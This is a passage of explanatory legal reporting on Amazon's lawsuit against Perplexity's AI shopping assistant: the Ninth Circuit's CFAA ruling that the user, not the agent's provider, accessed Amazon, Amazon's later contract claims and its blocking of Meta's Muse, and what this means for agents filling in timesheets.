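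The trial judge, Maxine Chesney, agreed with Amazon in March 2026 and temporarily barred the Assistant from the site. According to Courthouse News, she found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered accounts with the user's permission "but without authorization by Amazon", which implies that the user's permission alone was not enough.

On 4 August, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* describes this as the first ruling by a federal appeals court on whether agents may act for users on online platforms. The judges based their decision on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots on the user's machine and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back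 instructions. The user's browser then communicates with Amazon, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the ruling's central point, that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The user had therefore accessed Amazon, and Perplexity probably had not.

The court did not decide whether a user's permission overrides a site's objection, because Perplexity had probably not accessed the site at all. The judges also limited the ruling to the two hacking laws and to the evidence so far. Cooley points out that the result might be different for a company that exercised more control over its agent, or whose servers contacted the site directly. A provider that hosts the agent's browser could therefore be in a weaker legal position than one whose agent runs in the user's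 own browser, even if both agents make the same clicks.

The court interpreted the CFAA narrowly partly because it worried that Amazon's reading could make people criminally liable for using an agent. But if the user is the one who enters the site, she may also be the one who has broken its rules. The court pointed out in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on the case alongside McCarthy, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users.

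Goldman compares the case with an older one about a video-recording service, in which the court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. He expects courts to look more closely at what a provider does to help its users, and thinks the law could treat a provider as the actor if its help goes beyond some point, which is not yet defined. It would also be unclear who the law would treat as the actor if an agent prepared a timesheet almost completely and a contractor submitted it with one click.

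On 18 August, Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, according to FindLaw. The court refused on 10 September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint and also blocked Muse, an assistant from Meta. People who sent Muse to shop saw a message that an unauthorized agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon also complained that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, which matters for accountability because a site can't record an agent's involvement if it can't recognize the agent.

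In the latest ruling, the trial court judge removed parts of the amended complaint but allowed the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, Eslinger (2026) reported on 1 December in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*. The distinction between devices could matter because the August ruling depended on the route through the user's own machine. The judge has not decided whether Amazon is right.

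If the contractor's timesheet site forbids agents in its terms, her permission may still protect the agent's provider from liability under hacking laws, at least when the agent works through her own browser. But that permission gives her no established defence if the site closes her account or accuses her of breaking the contract.
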